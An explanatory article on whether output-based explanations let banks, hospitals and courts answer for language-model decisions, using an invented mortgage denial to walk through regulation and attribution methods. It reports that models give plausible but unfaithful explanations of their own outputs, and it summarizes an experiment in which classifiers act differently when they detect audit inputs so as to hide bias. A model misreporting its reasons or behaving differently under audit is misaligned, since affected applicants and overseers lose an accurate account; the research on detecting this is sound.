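# Output-based explanations and accountability for language models in finance, health and law

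## How a language model reaches a decision, and the argument about explaining it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce whole answers by repeating this step. Banks, hospitals and law firms now use or test these models for work where a mistake can lead to somebody being refused a loan, missing a treatment or losing a lawsuit. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) groups finance, healthcare and law because all three rely on professional expertise and confidential data, carry high legal risk, and need explainable and fair decisions.

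When a model recommends refusing a loan, the applicant will probably want to know why. The applicant can usually get an output-based explanation, which is an account of the decision based only on the model's input, its output, and text it wrote for the user. Some researchers argue that such accounts cannot support accountability, which means that somebody has to justify the decision and the person it affects can contest it. Their argument depends on how a model computes an answer, and one invented case can show the main steps.

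### A mortgage application, step by step

Dana Miller applies for a $340,000 mortgage on a house worth $400,000, a loan-to-value ratio of 85%. Miller earns $84,000 a year and has a credit score between 650 and 699. The lender's software puts these facts, with Miller's name and county, into a short prompt that instructs a language model to act as a mortgage underwriter and reply with "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

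The layout follows a prompt that Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England, gave to several models in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026). It simplifies real lending. They note that lenders do not normally let a language model judge credit risk alone, because established statistical models tend to do better on tables of figures. Lenders are more likely to use a mixed system, in which the language model reads documents and passes on what it extracts. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage-processing agents, includes tasks of this kind, such as finding deposits of possible foreign origin in a bank statement. The example here uses a one-letter decision to keep the arithmetic short enough to follow.

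The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Miller" might be one token and the income figure several. The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Engineers call this design a transformer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical transformer with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers for each token position. The model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied most closely, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, has 48 layers.

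Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms what has gathered at each position. Both add their result to the list of numbers already there:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$, while $a_{\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward steps. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes at each layer are its activations. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles about how transformers work, describes the layers as reading from this stream and writing back to it. Because layers add to the stream without erasing it, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. A late layer can still use what an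 early layer wrote about Miller's name.

Attention at each position can use only the text up to that point, so only the last position can draw on the whole application. The answer forms there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a transformer builds its output gradually rather than in one step at the final layer. In a 48-layer model, the final list of numbers at that position is the starting embedding plus 96 additions, none of which carries a label such as "checks the income". With a points-based credit scorecard, by contrast, anyone can read off how many points the income was worth.

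After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a large table of weights to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann force a choice between the two letters by setting every other logit to minus infinity. Suppose that Miller's application gets a logit of 2.0 for "A" and 1.2 for "B". A function named softmax turns these into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

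$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.2}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+3.32} = 0.69$$

Denial gets the remaining 0.31. These probabilities depend only on the gap of 0.8 between the two logits because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The software still has to pick a letter. One way is to always take the more likely token, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls greedy decoding. This always gives the same result for the same model and text. More commonly, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each logit by the temperature before applying softmax. The temperature makes a large difference for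 Miller.

| Temperature | Probability of approval | Probability of denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

At temperature 1, about three runs in ten would deny the loan and the rest would approve it. If Miller's run is one of the three, the denial is partly due to a random draw, and a letter that mentions only the loan-to-value ratio leaves that out. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers usually avoid greedy decoding because it produces generic and repetitive prose. That drawback matters little when the whole answer is a single character, so a lender could use greedy decoding to remove this source of chance.

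### Instruction tuning and reasoning traces

A model first learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. In a third stage, developers usually train the model towards answers that people prefer. Tripathy and Buckmann saw how much the later training matters when they gave the mortgage task to two versions of Gemma. The version that had gone through only the first stage approved every application, whatever the credit risk. They suspect this is because the letter "A" is more common than "B" in the training text. The instruction-tuned version approved more applicants as credit scores rose. An approval from the untuned version carried no information about the applicant, but a single approval letter would have looked the same from either version.

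Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, note that these steps can come from an explicit request to think step by step, or from training that rewards or demonstrates them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that reasoning models run the same next-token loop as other language models, so each step they write becomes part of the input to the final choice. If the model first writes that Miller's loan is about four times Miller's income, it then computes the logits for "A" and "B" from text that includes that sentence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

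### What someone could ask for afterwards

Suppose the answer was "B" and Miller complains. An investigator could ask for four kinds of evidence:

- The decision. This is the letter itself, perhaps with its probability if the lender kept it.
- An explanation written for the user. Somebody asks the model why, and it writes a paragraph. It does so by the same next-token procedure, with the question and its own earlier answer now part of the input. Nothing in that procedure makes the paragraph a record of the earlier computation.
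- The reasoning trace, if there was one. The model wrote it before the answer, so it could have influenced the answer.
- The activations. Anyone who has the model's weights and the exact text can compute them again. For an open-weight model such as Gemma, whose parameters Google has published, that includes outsiders. For a proprietary model the investigator needs the developer's help.

The activations are the fullest record and the hardest to read. For a 100-token application, the 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per position would produce about 13 million numbers, counting only the residual stream after each layer. An output-based explanation uses neither the activations nor the trace. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes explaining a particular output from studying a model's inner workings, which it calls mechanistic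 interpretability.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is faithful if it correctly states the factors that caused the output and how they combined. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a hypothetical medical example. A model trained on old patient records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the reasons. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction. In fact, the model relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the physician cannot tell that it is unfaithful by reading it.

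Agarwal and colleagues think training pushes models towards plausible explanations. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then reward answers that human raters find coherent. Neither step checks whether an explanation matches the computation behind an answer.

Checking the facts in an explanation also does not show whether they influenced the model's decision. Miller's loan-to-value ratio is 85%, so a letter that cites it is accurate on that point whether or not the ratio affected the logits. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of research on explaining language models, lists truthfulness separately from faithfulness.

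Barez and colleagues give a more exact definition, with four conditions that they apply to reasoning traces. If a trace gives insufficient income as the reason for denying Miller's loan, that reason has to be causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite should change the decision. The denial has to depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as a hint elsewhere in the prompt. The trace has to be complete, so it cannot leave out Miller's name if the name affected the decision, though it need not list every internal calculation as long as it captures the parts that mattered. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of logic or lending law, but Barez and colleagues are less strict about this condition, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would have to report the bad reasoning.

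It is difficult to know when an explanation meets this demanding standard, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers instead use indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The argument in four premises

Herrera contends that surface-level transparency is not enough for institutions to answer for what their models do. One of Herrera's examples is an applicant who has been refused credit and needs a transparent explanation in order to challenge the refusal, and the survey looks to research on internal mechanisms for part of the remedy. With the points about bias and instability added, the argument has four premises:

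1. Accountability for a decision requires showing what the decision depended on.
2. Output-based explanations do not show this.
3. Models can carry bias that equal outcomes conceal, and can answer the same case differently on different occasions, so the gap matters in practice.
4. Reasoning traces and internal evidence, meaning findings that people obtain by reading or changing a model's activations or weights, can fill the gap.

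If all four premises hold, a bank or hospital that wants to be accountable for a model's decisions has to inspect the model's traces and internals. If only the fourth is false, inspection would not help, and the argument instead supports keeping language models out of such decisions.

Each premise is disputed. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) challenges the first by treating explanation as something people work out together in a particular setting. It questions whether the relevant reasons already exist inside a model, ready to be read off. Legal duties to explain, which differ between credit, medicine and law, may also require less than this premise implies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* challenges the second premise on the grounds that a person who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification on the merits, which a model can supply,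 rather than a report of its activations.

On the third premise, it is unclear how much a hidden association matters if it never changes a decision in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann regard it as a real risk but leave open whether developers should remove demographic information from a model entirely, since it may also serve legitimate purposes. Critics dispute both halves of the fourth premise. Barez and colleagues hold that a reasoning trace is not sufficient without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a factor and still be faithful. As for internal evidence, Tripathy and Buckmann found a racial signal in Gemma's activations but could not trace it to a specific feature that a person could name.

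## What accountability requires in credit, medicine and law

The first premise of the argument is that nobody can be accountable for a decision without showing what it depended on. Whether this is true depends on what accountability is for. In credit, medicine and law, it serves four main purposes: letting the affected person contest a decision, detecting discrimination, assigning fault, and correcting the system. Each purpose requires different information about how the decision was made.

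To contest the denial, Dana Miller first needs to know which facts the lender used, because one of them may be wrong. If a clerk typed $48,000 instead of $84,000, Miller can ask for a correction without understanding the model. If the facts are right, Miller needs to know which of them counted against the application. Herrera uses the term contrastivity for an explanation's ability to show why the model chose one outcome over another. A list of everything in the prompt would not show that. Miller might also succeed without knowing what caused the denial, by showing that the application meets the lender's published criteria.

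Detecting discrimination is harder because it requires finding out whether Miller's race or sex, or a proxy such as a name or county, affected the decision. A good reason for the denial does not settle this. An 85% loan-to-value ratio is a good reason to refuse a mortgage, but the lender might still have accepted the same ratio from somebody with a different name.

Assigning fault mostly requires knowing who chose the model, who wrote the prompt, which version was running, and whether anybody reviewed the answer. The cause of the error matters when the parties blame each other, for example if the bank blames the developer's model and the developer blames the bank's prompt. Correcting the system requires more general causal knowledge, enough to predict which other applications will go wrong. Engineers can sometimes correct it without that knowledge by replacing the model and checking that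 the error rate falls.

These tasks draw on three kinds of evidence:

- The causal basis is the set of factors that changed the output. Miller's might be that the model would have approved the loan with a credit score above 700.
- A justification is a reason that supports the decision on its merits, whether or not it produced the decision. If the lender's policy caps loans at 80% of a house's value, the cap justifies the denial even if the model never used it.
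- A record covers the process: the data, the model version, the people involved and the steps they took.

The first premise is about the causal basis, so it holds only for legal duties that require that basis. Many duties require one of the other two instead.

### Credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a refused applicant has a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one, such as the age of a car,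 whose connection to creditworthiness the applicant may not see.

The rule requires lenders to state the actual cause of a denial. A lender that denied Miller because of a low credit score but cited the loan-to-value ratio would break it, however sensible the ratio sounded. The regulation's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also bars lenders from ticking the closest factor on a standard form when they actually used a different one.

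But Regulation B requires little detail. Lenders must state the factors that a faithful explanation would state, but not how those factors combined, or how or why each one hurt the applicant. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The CFPB commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a points-based scorecard to choose the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. With invented points for Miller, the two methods give different reasons.

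| Factor | Miller's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 52 | 12 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Income | 35 | 36 | 1 | 37 | 2 |

Credit history is the main reason by the first method, and the loan-to-value ratio is by the second. Both answers are legitimate because the main reason depends on whom the lender compares Miller with. So the law does not assume a single correct list of causes, even for a model that anyone can read.

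Both methods need separate points for each factor, which a language model does not have. Lenders can instead use feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed. It is also unclear which part of the rule applies to language models. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically validated scoring system as a "judgmental system", and a language model prompted to act as an underwriter would probably count as one. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a factor counts as reviewed just because it is in the prompt, any fact in the application would qualify, and the duty would require almost nothing of lenders. The requirement to disclose principal reasons suggests a stricter reading, in which a factor counts only if it affected the decision.

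In a mixed system, the letter can accurately state the reason for a denial without revealing the mistake behind it. Suppose a language model misreads Miller's bank statement and gives a scorecard a savings figure that is too low, and the scorecard then denies the loan. "Insufficient savings" correctly names the factor that the scorecard used, but Miller can contest it only by realizing that the figure is wrong.

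### What US regulators have withdrawn

Older summaries of this area often cite two CFPB circulars on algorithmic lending that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the same principle to sample forms, so a reason from the checklist was sufficient only if it was specific and indicated the principal reason for the denial. Regulation B and its commentary still require lenders to give the factors they actually considered, but the agency's statement that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from this duty is no longer in effect.

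In a larger change, the CFPB removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B in April 2026 (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, which covered what is called disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender could not justify it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change, quotes the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if they work as proxies for a protected trait and somebody designed or applied them "with the intention" of helping or harming people because of that trait. The group confirms that the rules on denial notices and record keeping have not changed.

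The new wording affects which evidence is useful. Suppose an investigator proves that a model uses Miller's county as a stand-in for race. Under the revised regulation, this would probably not be enough, because the investigator would also have to show what people at the lender intended. Evidence of intent would come from emails, design documents and test results that managers saw and ignored, not from the model's activations.

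Miller has another option because the loan is a mortgage. According to the NCLC article, disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow similar claims for other kinds of credit. Such a claim starts from outcomes across many applicants, so it does not require anyone to examine the model's internals either.

The revised regulation took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn it, but they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

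Federal guidance on testing bank models also covers language models less than it used to. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should validate and monitor models, but it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance is unenforceable, and the OCC states that it will not criticize banks for not following it. The regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. In November, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, which may fill part of the gap.

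Under other credit rules, a lender must identify the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a denial. The lender must still give the reasons for the denial. If late payments on the report led to it, the CFPB commentary requires the lender to cite the late payments. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). This would help Miller find a mistyped income, but it would not show whether the income affected the denial.

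### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring the causal basis. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

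The Court explained the right in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

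The words "actually applied" exclude a justification constructed afterwards, so the first premise holds for this duty. But the Court wanted a short causal account specific to the individual. For Miller, it might be that the model would have approved the loan at an income of $95,000. A lender could look for that figure by rerunning the model with different incomes, without examining its activations. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether lenders have to inspect a model's internals.

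The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds three duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that help judges research or apply the law.

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions have to describe the system's accuracy and known risks. They have to cover its ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable".
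- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the temptation to trust it automatically, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 gives the affected person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

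None of these articles clearly requires an account of what caused a particular output. Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern what a system can do in general, and an overseer could satisfy Article 14 by rejecting a bad recommendation without knowing why the model made it. Article 86 is more ambiguous. The system's "role" is a matter of record, for instance that it made a recommendation and an underwriter accepted it. The "main elements" could mean the factors that influenced the model's output or the reasons the bank gives to justify its decision. A bank would probably prefer the second reading because it is easier to comply with.

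Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postpones most obligations in the chapter containing Articles 13 and 14. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and National Law Review confirms that this includes credit assessment. For AI built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

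Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear when it takes effect in practice. It refers to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, states that the rules for those systems start in December 2027. Relying on Article 86 before then would be risky for an applicant, but the GDPR right already applies.

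### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from that category. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. This requirement sounds as if it calls for an explanation of the model. The software must also meet other conditions, including that it does not analyze medical images.

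The "basis" here is something a clinician can check against the patient and medical knowledge. If a program recommends a drug and cites the patient's kidney function and a treatment guideline, a doctor can look up both. The FDA's guidance also recommends a plain-language description of the software's methods and data, and of how well it performed in validation studies. A developer can provide all of this without anyone knowing which features of the patient's record influenced the model's output. The physician in Agarwal and colleagues' epilepsy example might well have been satisfied with the stated basis for the prediction, although the model had not used it.

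The test requires a justification, which is reasonable for its purpose of keeping the clinician in charge of the decision. If the clinician actually works through the evidence and reaches the same conclusion, the patient's decision has good reasons behind it, wherever the suggestion came from. The protection is weaker when the clinician is in a hurry or cannot easily check the claim.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device, and the developer may then have to show that it is safe and effective. An opaque program can pass that kind of review based on its results.

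HIPAA, the US law on health information, gives patients a right of access to the records that hospitals and insurers hold about them. If nobody wrote down why a model recommended a treatment, this right does not oblige the hospital to find out. Herrera's survey therefore overstates the law when it describes HIPAA as giving patients access to understandable rationales for clinical decisions.

### Courts

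Judges have to give reasons that justify their decisions. In García Ruiz v. Spain (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial requires courts to state adequate reasons for their judgments, though they need not answer every argument in detail. In US federal courts, a judge who tries a civil case without a jury has to state the findings of fact and the conclusions of law separately. An appeal court can then check whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the law supports the conclusions without knowing what first persuaded the judge.

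The Wisconsin Supreme Court used this approach for an opaque algorithm in State v. Loomis (2016). Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS's developer kept the program's weightings secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they were not decisive, and required judges to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence. The defendant therefore got a justification from the judge but no causal account of the score. This works only if the other factors would have led to the same sentence without the score, which is difficult to verify.

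US courts usually accept a justification and a record, and are reluctant to look for the real reason behind a decision unless they have grounds to suspect a pretext. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court held that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision, and compared this to questioning a judge about a judgment. But in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights, and the Court rejected this reason after concluding from the evidence that it was contrived.

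### The comparison with human decision-makers

These rules support the common objection to the first premise that institutions hold people to account every day without inspecting their brains. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Debevoise, applies this objection to mortgages. A loan officer who turns somebody down cannot list every influence on the decision, which may include general worries about the economy, or say how much weight each one had. The officer can give the applicant the main factors, and the post argues that the law requires no more from a language model.

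The post distinguishes "model explainability", an account of the inner workings that produced an output, from "rationale explainability", an account of the factors that weighed most heavily. It argues that being unable to see inside a model matters for some decisions and not others. Nobody needs to know why an image generator chose a particular font, for example. A mortgage applicant needs to know the rationale, data and process behind the decision, but not each step of the computation. The post compares this to a doctor who can treat an infection without following every immune cell.

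This seems right about how much detail the law requires. But the factors that weighed most heavily are still causes, so Debevoise has shown only that lenders need a rough version of the causal basis, not that they can do without it. A rough version can still be wrong, as when a doctor blames a virus for food poisoning. Debevoise also concedes that a language model's own answer to "why?" will almost certainly be inaccurate. When it argues that an AI tool for scoring résumés could match a human reviewer, it assumes that the tool can name its two most important factors. The two sides disagree about whether anybody can identify those factors reliably.

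There are also reasons to treat models differently from people. A loan officer who lies about a denial can be cross-examined or fired, which gives the officer a reason to be careful. A model faces no such consequences, so the lender and its staff have to be held accountable instead. One model may also handle far more applications than any officer, and a recurring error would then affect all of them.

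A model is easier to test than a loan officer. A bank can submit the same application to a model a thousand times, changing only the name, and count the denials. It can't run that test on a loan officer, who would remember the file. If the bank holds its model only to the standard it applies to its staff, it will miss evidence that it could never get from a person.

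## What inputs and outputs leave unexplained

A bank can rerun its model any number of times and still be unable to tell Dana Miller why the model denied the loan. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, each of which needs a different remedy.

The simplest obstacle is secrecy. Publishing the weightings of COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, would have removed much of its opacity. Similarly, a bank that pays to use a proprietary language model normally never sees its weights. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. Miller probably cannot read source code or a table of regression coefficients, but a consultant or regulator could read them on Miller's behalf.

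The remaining kind of opacity comes from the computation itself. Even an expert with Gemma's published weights cannot follow its 96 unlabeled additions the way a loan officer follows a scorecard, so neither disclosing the weights nor training people removes it.

Output-based methods avoid all three because they require only the ability to run the model and see its outputs. The argument's second premise is that the resulting explanations do not show what a decision depended on. That criticism applies to some of these methods much more than to others.

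### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method of feature attribution called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the model in the neighborhood of one case with a formula simple enough to read. To apply it to Miller, an analyst would:

1. Split the application into pieces that a person can recognize, such as the income, the credit score and the county.
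2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and note the probability of approval.
4. Make the copies that most resemble the original count for more.
5. Fit a formula that adds up one score for each piece present, using only a handful of pieces, and report those scores.

In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

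Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is a candidate formula. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ gives nearby copies more weight in that measure, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated formulas.

LIME can find faults in a classifier without anyone examining its internal workings. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem.

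The method also has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. If the model reacts to something the chosen pieces cannot represent, such as the tone of a whole letter, no score will capture it. If the model's behavior near the case is too irregular for a formula that only adds, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. The analyst can at least measure how well the formula matches the model's outputs on the altered copies and report a poor fit.

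### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The features are the players, and the payoff is the model's output. Each feature receives the average change it makes when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join:

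$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a group of features that does not include feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

An applicant has a high loan-to-value ratio (feature A) and a low credit score (feature B). The table gives the probability of denial from two invented models.

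| What the model knows | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only A, the high ratio | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Only B, the low score | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two features have two possible orderings, and each ordering counts for half. In the first model, A adds 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and 0.5 if it comes second (from 0.4 to 0.9). B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second.

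$$\phi_A=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3+0.5)=0.4\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2+0.4)=0.3$$

The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this rule meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the difference, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

In the second model, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.3 in either order, so the shares are again 0.4 and 0.3. But the two models can lead to different decisions. Suppose the lender denies anyone whose probability is above 0.55, and the applicant improves the credit score until it no longer counts against the loan. The probability falls to 0.5 under the first model, so the lender approves the loan, but only to 0.6 under the second, so the lender refuses again. An applicant who received only the two shares couldn't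 tell which would happen.

SHAP also depends on how the analyst represents a missing feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst fills the gap with values from a background group of applicants and averages the results. A different background group can give different shares, much as Regulation B's two acceptable comparisons can give Miller different principal reasons. With 24 features there are also almost 17 million possible groups $S$ of features, so in practice analysts estimate the shares from a sample.

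### How feature attributions can mislead

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest lender could exploit that. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender. They added a detector to each that sent inputs it classified as real records to the biased rule and those it classified as artificial to a harmless rule that ignored race and gender.

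They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked a harmless feature first in every explanation for the defendants and communities, and in 91% of those for the loan applicants. For one defendant, the score for race went from −0.42 to zero, and an irrelevant feature received a score of the same size. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature, the attack moved the sensitive trait out of first place for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants. With two, it did so for 71% of the communities and 67% of the defendants. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real records, so they applied the bias less consistently.

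This experiment is old, used small classifiers, and requires somebody who intends to deceive. Researchers have since looked for defenses, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack also depends on the detector being able to tell test inputs from real applications. A realistic application in which only the race has changed would probably look real to the detector, so the test would expose the biased rule. The experiment shows that a clean attribution is poor evidence against discrimination when the lender has a motive to cheat, but not that every test based on inputs and outputs would fail.

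A more general problem affects honest lenders too. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods, including SHAP, that divide the difference between the output and a baseline among the features, and that treat a feature separately when it does not interact with others. They ask whether somebody who sees only a feature's share can tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature.

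They judge any such test by its sensitivity, which is how reliably it detects a certain behavior, and its specificity, which is how reliably it rules that behavior out when it is absent. Someone who flips a coin gets 50% on each. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so no test based only on the shares can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof constructs, for any share and any behavior near the case, a model that has both. The invented pair of lending models above is a small example of the same thing. Even a share of zero is uninformative. If a feature raises the probability of denial by 0.2 when it joins first and lowers it by 0.2 when it joins second, its share is zero although it matters in both situations. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that read near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility rules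 had no effect on survival. The theorem gives no support for that reading.

The theorem covers the worst case over a broad family of models, and a particular trained model might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. In almost all of them, SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the experiments used language models, but the theorem is a reason to distrust SHAP on a language model until somebody has checked it for that model and the question at hand.

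Bilodeau and colleagues also show what does work, which is to decide on a precise question and run the model many times. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature does. With $n$ random trials, the chance of detecting the effect is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1-0.6^n$$

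Five trials give 92%, with no false alarms. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features the analyst varies together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 trials. The limit on how fast the output can change is also a strong assumption. It isn't obvious how to set one for a language model, because adding the word "not" can reverse the answer.

### Counterfactual explanations

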